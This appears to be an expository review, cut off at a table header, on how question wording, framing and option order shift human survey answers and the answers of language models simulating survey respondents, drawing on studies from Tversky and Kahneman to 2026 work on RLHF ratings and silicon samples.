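Emphasis frames work mainly through retrieval. For example, people are more tolerant of an extremist rally when the question opens with free speech than when it opens with public safety. Many framing experiments gave each person only one side, but people usually hear both in a real political argument. In experiments published in 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault added a group that heard both frames. People who heard one frame leaned towards it, while those who heard both tended to answer in line with their own general political principles.

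In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing frames of different strengths. Two frames that people found equally convincing largely cancelled out, but a strong frame influenced people more than a weak one shown alongside it. Including both sides therefore does not by itself make a question neutral. For example, a question that gives a strong argument for refusing religious jokes and a weak one against is still one-sided.

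Pollsters sometimes present the other side only after a person has answered. For example, a respondent who favours a policy hears a drawback and can then change their answer. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) reports that a third to a half of respondents typically switched in past studies. Marshall collected every question of this kind in a large American archive and found that the rate varied. Some switchers had presumably not thought of the drawback before, while others may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

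### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known equivalence frame comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain programme. The other group read the same choice in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this second group chose the certain programme.

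Both programmes save 200 people on average in either version, so a difference in the facts can't explain the 50-point gap. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to how people judge outcomes. People compare outcomes with a reference point, and they avoid risk when the outcomes look like gains but accept it when they look like losses.

David Mandel proposed a rival explanation at the comprehension step. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The first programme would then be better than the second, and people would have good reason to favour it more. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, tested this by adding the word "exactly" and still found the framing effect.

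The framing effect has also been replicated in large studies. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports on 13 effects that laboratories in many places tried to replicate. Gain and loss framing was one of the ten that replicated consistently, though with a smaller gap than in the original. The sample and the setting made little difference. FORRT's entry on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* records four successful replications of experiments from the 1981 paper and no failures. Only some of these used the disease problem, but one that did, from 2021, found the effect with real diseases as well as invented ones.

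### The order of the options

In the 1984 General Social Survey, people picked the three most desirable qualities for a child to have from a card listing 13. About two thirds saw the list in its standard order and the rest saw it reversed. "Has good manners" was chosen by 26% of people when it was at the top of the card and 10% when it was at the bottom. "Is honest" was chosen by 66% when it was near the top and 48% when it was near the bottom. Items in the middle, whose position hardly changed, got much the same support on both cards.

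The order of the card changed how these values ranked. Good manners came fifth on the standard card and eleventh on the reversed one, while being considerate of others rose from sixth to third. But the pattern behind the choices barely changed. On both cards, people differed along a single dimension, from those who valued obedience and manners to those who valued judgment and curiosity, and each quality was related to that dimension in much the same way.

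People who read a list of options favour those at the top, because they consider the first ones with a fresh mind and may stop when they find enough good ones. People who hear the options tend to favour those at the end. In a telephone survey, hearing the second option interrupts any thinking about the first, and the last option is still in memory when they answer. Holbrook and colleagues examined 548 split ballots from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, each reversing the order of two options. On average, an option gained 2.2 points from coming last. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant advantage for the last option, and fewer than 2% showed one for the first.

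The advantage an option gained from coming last was larger when the question was hard to follow, when the options were full sentences, and when the options were not opposites (for example, whether Bill Clinton was trustworthy or dangerous). It also grew by about 0.03 points for every earlier question in the interview, so it would be nearly two points larger for the sixtieth question than for the first. However, Holbrook and colleagues found no such growth within the first 20 questions.

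### Who is most affected

Pollsters have long believed that wording mainly sways people who have little education or no firm opinion. For option order, they are right about education. In the Gallup experiments, the advantage of the last option was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 points among those who had been to college. Age made no difference. In the 1984 experiment, too, the order of the options on the card had more effect on people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. This is what one would expect if order effects come from people trying to save effort, since answering carefully takes more effort for these respondents.

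For changes in wording, unlike changes in the order of options, Rasinski found no general tendency for less educated people to be more affected, and in some cases found the reverse. In 1984, among people with some college education, 51.0% wanted more spent on "solving the problems of big cities" and 17.9% on "assistance to big cities", a gap of 33 points. Among people who had not finished high school, the gap was 19 points. Rasinski suggested that a phrase may trigger more associations in educated people. A simulation that made only its less educated personas sensitive to how a question is asked would therefore match the human pattern for option order but not for wording.

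Changes to a question seem to have less effect on people who are surer of their opinions. This is one of the earlier findings that Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* to compare models with people. They also list changes that people are robust to, such as misspelled words and jumbled letters. A human benchmark should include these as well as the changes with large effects. Typing errors have about zero effect on people's answers, so any shift they cause in a model's answers is larger than the human effect.

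### What the answers are measuring

All these experiments show that H(w), the share of people who choose an answer under wording w, depends on w. They do not determine T, the true figure that the survey is meant to measure. Researchers have given three accounts of how respondents form their answers, and each leads to a different T.

**A stable attitude, measured with noise.** Everybody has a settled position, and an answer is

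answer = attitude + push from the wording + random slip

On this account, T is the distribution of attitudes in the population, and the effect of the wording is a bias, which better questions would reduce. The 1984 experiment on children's qualities fits this account quite well, because the same underlying dimension appeared under both orders. The threshold explanation of "forbid" fits it quite well too.

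The main evidence against the view that people answer survey questions by reporting attitudes they already hold comes from Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political question again much later, their two answers were often only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no attitude on the issue and had picked an answer to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were vague, and that most people's attitudes looked stable after a correction for measurement error. The dispute has never quite been settled, since answers can be unreliable either because the question is unclear or because the respondent has no attitude on the issue.

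John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people hold many partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer by averaging whichever come to mind most easily at that moment. Palmer and Duch, in *Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy*, describe respondents as drawing on ideas at the "top of their heads" and raise the worry that this might make answers about the economy unstable.

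Suppose a person has ten considerations about an extremist rally, six about free speech and four about public safety, and answers from whichever one comes to mind. Without prompting, they would allow the rally 60% of the time. If the question opens with public safety, and this makes each safety consideration twice as likely to come to mind, the chance that they allow the rally falls to 6/(6 + 8), or 43%. They would now probably say no, although their beliefs haven't changed. If the question mentions both sides and doubles the weight of both, the chance returns to 12/(12 + 8), or 60%, which is why competing frames can cancel. A person whose ten considerations all favor the same answer will give that answer to any of these questions, which would explain why wording affects confident people less.

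Here T is the balance of considerations in people's minds before the question shifts it. Averaging over a set of wordings is a reasonable way to estimate that balance, provided the wordings shift it in different directions. But if 60% of a sample would allow the rally, 60% of the public might firmly support allowing it, or everyone might be torn six to four in favor. You can't tell from a single survey which is true, and the two cases call for different policies.

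Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no preference until asked for one, and then build it from whatever is in the question. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which people choose option A over option B but then rate B higher on a numerical scale. The disease problem also supports this view. Both versions contain the same facts, so it is hard to say which majority shows what the students really wanted.

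If this is right, no T exists apart from a procedure for asking. The average over a wording set is then an average of several constructed answers, not an estimate of an answer people already had. A researcher can still defend one procedure as fairer than another, for example because it gives people both sides and time to think, but that is an argument about how a public ought to make up its mind, not about which procedure measures more accurately.

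No single explanation fits all the experiments. People have had decades to form a view of welfare, and the gap between their answers to different wordings probably reflects real but conflicting considerations. But nobody has a settled view on how to respond to a fictional disease. Questions about how a chatbot should behave are probably more like the disease question, because most people have never had to consider them.

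### Unstable ratings in the data that train models

AI developers already depend on answers to such questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that would score well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers have worked hard on combining these ratings but have done very little to check whether the ratings express preferences at all. They place each rating on a scale that runs from no preference, to a preference constructed on the spot, to a genuine preference.

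The researchers first looked in PRISM, a public collection of ratings, for people who had scored the identical exchange more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to a chatbot that had answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand and attributed 25 to the lack of an attitude, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to mistakes such as not reading the reply, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These proportions can't be generalized to all ratings, because the researchers picked only inconsistent cases. The sorting is also partly circular, since they classed a case as lacking an attitude largely when they could think of no reason to have one.

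A second collection, PluriHarms, allowed a test of wording. In it, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In about 17% of comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Whether the pairs are equivalent is debatable, since one matches a question about the degrees of senior executives at Goldman Sachs with a question about where its chief executive went to college.

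In two of these pairs, individual scores changed with the wording, but the average changed substantially in only one. For the reactor requests, the mean score was 79.6 under one wording and 64.7 under the other. For the requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the means were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual changes almost exactly cancelled out. A split ballot on the software requests would have found no wording effect, and an analyst might have concluded that people had firm views about them.

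The researchers also ran a new survey with 15 participants, who each scored 15 chatbot replies and two pairs of reworded requests. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points and was statistically significant for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an average of 17.7 would require either that those two people moved across most of the scale or that nearly all of the other thirteen moved together by just under 15 points. The survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it small and supplementary.

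Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms scored requests as more harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Age, politics and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues take the results as a sign that unstable ratings bias the data towards permissiveness. The pattern could also arise because somebody who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while somebody who uses the middle of the scale has plenty. In that case, a developer who discarded inconsistent raters might be discarding people with moderate views.

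## How rewording a question changes model answers

People change their answers when a question says "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare", but not when it contains a spelling mistake. A simulated respondent may keep the same answer when people would change theirs, or change its answer when people would not. Testing a model therefore involves measuring both how far its answers shift when the wording changes and whether they shift as human answers do. Researchers have studied the first more, because it requires no human respondents.

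### Changes that people ignore

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to compare models with people systematically. They took questions from Pew surveys and wrote a second version of each, designed to trigger a bias that survey researchers had already found in people. These biases included the asymmetry between forbidding and not allowing, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a question contains. The rest involved changing the order of the answer options, leaving out "don't know" or adding a middle category. As a control, they also made versions that differed from the original only in typing errors or scrambled letters.

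For each pair of versions, they counted how often a model chose the option that people are known to shift towards, and subtracted one count from the other. They averaged these differences over all the questions and tested whether the average differed from zero. To resemble people, a model had to shift in the human direction when the rewording was meant to trigger a bias, and not shift when the only change was typing errors.

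The nine models, which included several versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, generally failed to match human response patterns, and those trained with human feedback (RLHF) did particularly badly. Some models shifted in the human direction on a given bias, but they also shifted when a word was mistyped, so their answers probably react to almost any change in the text. Without the typo control, a researcher might have concluded that these models had learned that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow".

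The comparison covered only the direction of the wording effects, because the human side came from published trends and not from people answering these exact question pairs. It therefore can't be used to calculate excess sensitivity, which is the model's wording effect minus the human one. An average over questions can also hide large shifts that cancel out, as happened with the PluriHarms ratings of software requests. All nine models are now obsolete.

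Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, used somewhat newer models and more kinds of change. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The largest models were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered every version of every question 25 times, producing 167,400 answers in total. The models were not given a persona to simulate.

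Another model reworded the questions, either by replacing five words with synonyms or by rephrasing the whole question, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They called a question fully robust if the 25 answers to the new version had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. The two largest models often met this standard on more than half of the questions, while the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, met it on fewer than 5% on average. In most models, rephrasing the question disrupted the answers more than synonyms did. Wrong characters disrupted them more than swapped letters, perhaps because people often swap letters by mistake, so models see many examples in the text they learn from. Rephrasing the question and reversing the options at the same time was the most disruptive change for eight of the nine models.

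One of the changes added a plea after the answer options, saying that the question was very important to the researcher and that the model had better not refuse it. Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the same distribution of answers with and without the plea on 82% of the questions, but Llama 3.2 1B did so on only 11%. The plea increased refusals in two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B.

The test of full robustness is very strict, and stricter for some models than for others. If a model picked between two answers at random, with equal chances whatever the wording, two sets of 25 answers would split the same way only about 11% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the smaller models did answer more randomly, so part of their apparent sensitivity to wording may be random variation. A model that always gives the same answer to a given wording fails only when a rewording changes that answer.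 The test also counts a shift of one answer in 25 as a failure, just like a complete reversal. The study is good evidence that rewording changes even the larger models' answers on many questions, but it doesn't show by how many points.

### Words that only the model reads

A person in a survey reads or hears the question. A simulated respondent also gets a persona and instructions. The public never sees these, so their wording can't affect H(w), the share of real people who would choose an answer. If rewording them changes the simulated result, the whole shift either introduces an error or corrects one.

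Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that answers from ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, the model most people were then using, shifted with the personal details in the prompt. They built personas from 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES) and asked the model for each persona's "feeling thermometer" scores, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), towards various groups. The average scores were close to the human averages. But when the researchers removed the political details and kept demographic ones such as age, race and income, the errors grew sharply for the political parties, liberals and conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. Personas with only the political details were about as accurate as the full ones.

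Even changing the pronoun in the prompt affected the results. The main version addressed the model as "you" ("You are a 45-year-old..."). When the researchers wrote the persona in the first person instead, the simulated public looked less polarised, but the scores were less accurate overall. Someone measuring how much Americans dislike each other could therefore get a milder result with "I am" or a harsher one with "you are".

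Their most troubling result involved no rewording. They ran one simple prompt in April, June and July 2023 and compared the scores. The line that best predicted the June scores from the April ones was

June score = 4.6 + 0.93 × April score

which is close to no change. For July it was

July score = 19 + 0.75 × April score

Two groups that scored 20 and 80 in April would on average have scored 34 and 79 in July, so a gap of 60 points would have shrunk to 45. Between the two runs, OpenAI had updated the model but kept the product name. The old version was available only until September 2023, so nobody can now repeat the April run. Such updates are a problem for any study of wording in a commercial model. If a company tests one version of a question in spring and another in summer, it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the update. A split ballot therefore has to put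 both versions to the same model at the same time.

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, tested the much more recent models Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In a 2022 European survey, young adults (18 to 34) were lonelier than people aged 65 and over, the reverse of the stereotype. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the older group scored 1.00 point lower in France, 0.89 in Italy, 1.10 in Poland and 1.30 in Sweden. The researchers asked each model to answer as a younger or an older person from each country. They used three different introductions, kept the loneliness questions the same, and collected 50 answers for each combination.

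In Sweden, which age group Mistral portrayed as lonelier depended on the introduction. Averaged over the three introductions, the gap was 0.03 points, compared with 1.30 among humans. In the other three countries, Mistral reversed the human pattern. It portrayed older people as lonelier than younger people by between 0.93 and 1.37 points, and it did so under every introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra also reversed the human pattern in Italy and Poland under all three. Only DeepSeek got the direction right in all four countries, although it portrayed both age groups as less lonely than they are.

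The Swedish result shows that an innocuous change in the instructions can still reverse a finding in a 2026 model. The French, Italian and Polish results show that consistent answers can be wrong. A researcher who tried three introductions for Poland would have got the same answer each time and been wrong to trust it. Averaging the three answers would not have helped, because they shared the same bias. The human figures are also somewhat uncertain. In a second sample, recruited from online volunteers, the French gap was 0.52 points, about half as large as in the first. But in both samples, young people were lonelier in all four countries.

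Some researchers deliberately reword the text to make a simulation more accurate, usually by reducing social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that sounds good. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for this bias by giving models a personality questionnaire either one question at a time or ten at once, which makes it easier to recognise as a test. Every model they tried leaned towards the flattering answers, and larger and newer models leaned further, so the bias may not fade as models improve.

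Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried four remedies on two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1-mini. They used 5,441 personas and ten questions from the ANES survey on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and gay marriage. The first remedy was to reword the question neutrally and in the third person. For example, the model had to say how "this respondent" would assess more spending on health insurance, rather than whether it favoured the increase itself. The second remedy inverted the meaning of the question, the third told the model to reason analytically, and the fourth asked it to be sincere.

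Asking for sincerity or analysis had no systematic benefit, and inverting the question gave mixed results. The neutral third-person wording brought answers closer to human ones in two of the three models, but an average improvement over ten questions may come from only a few of them. When Chapala and colleagues tested whether their effects would hold for similar questions, most did not. The exception was third-person wording without the other edits, which reliably made the small Llama model's answers more accurate and reduced the lean towards desirable answers in both that model and GPT-4.1-mini.

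The lean may have been political rather than a preference for desirable answers. Every answer the researchers identified as desirable was also the more left-wing one, so a model with a political lean would produce much the same pattern. To keep track of this, they recorded how far each question divides left from right.

Chapala and colleagues gave the model the new wording and compared its answers with people's answers to the old wording. In the notation used earlier, they tried to make M(w′) equal H(w). This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the original survey. But people also give answers that sound good, and neutral or third-person questions reduce this in people too. A simulation that matches H(w) perfectly will therefore reproduce any such distortion in people's answers to the original question. Because no people answered the new wording, the comparison also can't show whether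 their answers would have changed as much as the model's.

### Changes that move people

None of these studies tested whether a model can predict how people will react when the text they read changes. The best evidence that one can comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments run on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In experiments like these, randomly assigned groups read different messages or versions of a text and then answer the same questions. Many are in effect split ballots on wording or framing.

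The researchers had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses under each condition and subtracted one simulated average from another, as one would with human responses. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human predictors. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. The correlation also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not just recalling results it had read. Several openly available models also predicted the effects well.

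The simulated effects were also systematically too large. In a commentary on the study, Bickley puts them at around twice the real size. This doesn't show up in a correlation, which stays the same if every simulated effect doubles. If a change of wording moves people's answers by 6 points, a simulation that doubles the effect will show 12, so the excess sensitivity is 6 points. The doubling can only be a rough average, because it would turn the 40-point gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" into 80 points, which is almost too large for the scale.

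How can GPT-4 be this good at predicting the effects of a text when other models stumbled over typing errors? The two findings are compatible, since one can think of a simulated effect as having two parts:

simulated effect = a × human effect + e

The change in a model's answers equals a times the human effect, plus e. Here a is how much the model exaggerates the human effect, roughly 2 in these experiments, and e is any movement unrelated to how people react. Typing errors isolate e because their effect on people is about zero, which makes the first term about zero too. An archive of experiments that researchers designed to move people mostly tests the first term. If the human effects vary a lot, e barely lowers the correlation between model and human effects.

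However, the size of e matters a lot when comparing two nearly equivalent wordings. Suppose a is 2 and e has a standard deviation of 5 points, a figure invented for illustration. If people move by 20 points, the simulation shows 40, give or take 5, and the direction is clear. If people move by 2 points, the simulation shows 4, give or take 5, and gets the direction wrong about one time in five. A large simulated wording effect is therefore decent evidence that people would also move, though by less, but a small one is very little evidence of how people would respond.

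This reading would also help explain a weaker result in the same paper. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large studies that each test many interventions. The correlations there were lower, though still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasters. Interventions aimed at the same outcome often have similar effects, so a forecaster has smaller differences to predict. Choosing between two fair wordings of a question seems more like distinguishing similar interventions than like predicting whether a strong message will work. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

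*Out of One, Many* proposed piloting questions on silicon samples. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using 22 questions that were new to the Baltimore Area Survey in 2026. They had GPT-4.1 simulate the 1,271 people who took part in the 2025 survey, describing each by a demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. The model could not have remembered the answers to the new questions, because the researchers ran the simulation and publicly registered its predictions before anyone had answered them. Then 1,161 residents took the survey.

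The simulation ranked the 22 questions by their average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ordering). Two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2. Two random halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly (0.98), so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the model. The correlation is uncertain because there are so few questions, with a range of 0.34 to 0.90. The simulation was very good at predicting which questions would divide city residents from those of the surrounding county (0.88). It failed to rank questions by how much people disagreed about them (0.31), and its simulated residents agreed with each other more than real ones do.

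The model's average for a question was typically off by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some errors were much larger. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when 37.5% had. It also predicted that people walked a few times a week, when they walked a few times a month.

Bafna and colleagues compared different questions, such as one about windows and one about local businesses. Someone choosing between two drafts of the same question needs to know how far the answers to the drafts will differ. An error of 0.06 is 6 points on a 100-point scale, which is larger than the difference of about 4 points that calling drug spending "rehabilitation" made in the 1986 experiments. The error would cancel if both drafts shared it, but the Baltimore study couldn't test whether they do. Simulated respondents have so far proved useful for helping to decide which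 topics deserve space in a questionnaire, but they haven't yet been shown to be useful for choosing the wording.

### A possible mechanism

One explanation for why simulated respondents exaggerate the effect of a text is that they answer from too few considerations. In the over-determined answers that Suchecki and Florès found, the persona attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for people.

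Suchecki and Florès then deleted attributes from the personas. When they removed the top-ranked attribute, the second-ranked one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the top three eliminated about half of the variation that the persona had explained, and the remaining attributes made up for only 14 to 19% of what those three had contributed. The models answered as if they moved on to the next cue when the first was missing, though the researchers make no claim about what happens inside the models.

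Older results are consistent with this. Bisbee and colleagues found that personas with only political details predicted feelings towards political groups about as well as personas with all the details. Chapala and colleagues also found that a persona's ideology and party accounted for most of its effect on answers to political questions.

Suchecki and Florès deleted parts of the persona and didn't set out to compare wordings, so the following is an inference. If the cue closest in meaning to the question dominates, rewording the question may change which cue decides the answer, even though the persona stays the same.

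Suppose a persona values both tradition and freedom of expression, and that tradition alone would lead to "refuse" with a probability of 0.9 and freedom of expression alone with a probability of 0.2. The question "Should the chatbot refuse to write jokes that mock a religion?" is closer to tradition. If tradition therefore gets 80% of the weight, the probability of "refuse" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The question "Should the chatbot be free to joke about religion?" is closer to freedom of expression. If the weight of tradition therefore falls to 30%, the probability of "refuse" falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

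The wording would sway a real person with the same two values in a similar way, because a question brings some considerations to mind more easily than others. But the person also has memories, friends and moods that no persona lists, and these don't change when the question does. If the weight of tradition only falls from 60% to 50% for the person, the probability of "refuse" falls from 0.62 to 0.55, a drop of 7 points compared with the model's 35. And if the researcher counts only the more likely answer for each persona, a thousand personas like this one would go from all wanting the chatbot to refuse to all wanting it not to.

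The numbers are made up, but a researcher could easily test the idea. If it is right, a persona whose values all favor the same answer should give that answer under both wordings, whichever value dominates. Excess sensitivity to wording should be concentrated in personas with conflicting values, and it should shrink if the researcher deletes one of those values. A more detailed persona would not necessarily give steadier answers, because each added value is another that some wording could make dominant.

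Changes in which cue is closest can't fully explain why rewording a question changes a model's answers. A typing error leaves the question's meaning unchanged, so it shouldn't alter which cue is closest, yet typing errors changed the answers of the models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested. Rephrasing a question also changed the answers of the models that Rupprecht and colleagues studied, even though those models had no persona to draw on.

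## How option order, reply format and earlier questions change model answers

Changing the order of the options, the reply format or the question that comes before can change a model's answer, even when the wording of the question stays the same. People also react to the order of options and questions, but simulated respondents can have an additional bias towards a particular letter, whichever option it labels. This matters because many simulations collect answers by reading the probabilities of the letters A, B and C.

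### Option order and labels

The usual prompt contains the question, a list of options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researcher records the probability the model gives to each letter coming next, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a simulated respondent would choose "refuse" over "allow" 70% of the time based on content alone, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that labelling an option A multiplies its odds by 8. The respondent would then choose "refuse" 95% of the time when it is option A (odds of 56 to 3) and 23% of the time when it is option B (odds of 7 to 24).

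The standard remedy is to randomise the order of the options, as survey researchers also do with people. The average probability of "refuse" over the two orders is 59%. Neither option now has an advantage, but the estimate is still below 70%. A strong preference for A pushes the probability close to 100% in one order and close to 0% in the other, so the average moves towards 50%. A model that always chose A would average exactly 50% on every two-option question.

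Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found something close to this in 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, on matters such as sex, health insurance and income. They put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders where there were too many, and measured

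A-bias = P(the model chooses the option labelled A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, because every option carries the letter A equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was especially strong in the small ones. Training with instructions or human feedback did not weaken it. The models also went on favouring A when it was no longer at the top of the list, so they preferred the letter as well as the position.

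When answers were averaged over the option orders, the base models, which had no instruction training, split almost evenly on every question. This roughly matches Americans' answers on sex, but not on whether they have given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. The instruction-trained models varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

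None of these models had a persona, so they had no sex or income to report, and an even split is not unreasonable. The result doesn't show that a simulated respondent with a detailed persona would also split evenly. It matters more for studies of which groups' opinions a model expresses by default.

In the best known of these studies, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 Pew questions, scoring how closely each model matched each group from 0 to 1. To check for order effects, they shuffled the options and repeated the analysis. They report that the scores fell slightly, but the ranking of models and groups stayed largely the same. For people in the Northeast, for example, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 0.764 to 0.713, and that of the older ada from 0.819 to 0.809. Part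 of the drop may be because Pew's respondents had seen the options in their natural order.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation for a ranking that survives shuffling. A model whose answers split nearly evenly on every question will best match the groups whose members also split nearly evenly. On Pew's questions, these groups include people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, which Santurkar and colleagues had found the base models represented best. Widowed people and those over 65, whom the models represented badly, are among the furthest from an even split. Shuffling the options doesn't change how evenly a group divides, so the same groups still match the model best.

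Instruction-trained models can give nearly the same answer every time they are asked a question. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, put questions from well-known psychology studies to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, running most studies about 1,000 times. On some questions of taste or morality, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer, as if there were a correct one. Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the options for nine of these questions and counted an answer as robust if at least 90% of runs still gave it. Six of the nine answers were robust.

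The most striking failure was on a question about political views, where the model nearly always chose the last option. It called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order and strongly liberal in 99.3% of runs with the order reversed. Much the same happened when it was asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a helpful side effect. It gave the most praise on the scale in 99.2% of runs with one order and no praise in 96.3% of runs with the other.

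Randomising the order wouldn't have fixed the question about political views, because the average would have shown a public split about equally between strong conservatives and strong liberals, with almost nobody in between. A researcher who saw only that average could have mistaken an order effect for extreme polarisation.

### Order effects in newer models

These results are out of date, since the newest models in the three studies, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are from 2023 and 2024. Recent large models seem to have a weaker order effect on average. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to users, also tested for order effects and found that the option listed first gained 2.1 points on average, about as much as the last option gains in Gallup's telephone polls. For 82.7% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with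 the options reversed. Changing which letter stood for which answer had no effect.

The exception was gpt-5-mini, whose answers moved 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its view in its own words, but 23.3 points towards the last option when it had to answer yes or no. Applying the correction for one reply format to the other would have increased the bias.

Order can also change a comparison between groups. In the loneliness study, Li and colleagues ran a brief test with the answer options reversed. The simulated gap between older and younger adults grew from 1.00 to 1.33 points for Mistral. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it went from 0.50 points in one direction to 1.67 in the other. These figures are very rough because they rest on only six answers for each model, age group and order, and Li and colleagues treat them as a diagnostic. They are still a reason to check option order in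 current models too.

Small models remain sensitive to the direction of the response scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale shifted average answers from the 3.5-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, often counted to measure its size.) The researchers reversed the scale in half of their samples to offset the effect.

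*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) helps explain why option order affects some questions more than others. It studies general decision tasks rather than surveys, and compares a model's choice from an ordered list with its judgment of each option alone. Order mostly affected the model's choice among the few options it already ranked highest. It also changed the answer more often when the model was less certain, and models became less certain as the number of options grew.

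The invented example shows why option order affects confident answers less. If a respondent favours "refuse" by 99 to 1 on content, a letter that multiplies the odds of the other answer by 8 reduces the probability of "refuse" only to 99/(99 + 8), or 93%. The same letter reverses a preference of 7 to 3. Order is therefore likely to matter most for personas with mixed values and for questions with several plausible answers, such as a five-point scale on what a chatbot should refuse to do. A low average effect over many easy questions can hide large effects in these cases.

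### Forced choices, free text and stated percentages

To get a percentage from a model, researchers can make it pick an option, let it reply freely and convert the text into a rating, or ask it directly how the public would divide. *Survey Response Generation* compared versions of all three methods. It also tested how robust each was to changes in the order of the options (original or reversed) and their format (full text or labelled with letters).

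The table shows how closely a simulated respondent's answers to these versions agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| How the researcher collected the answer | 1–3 billion | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
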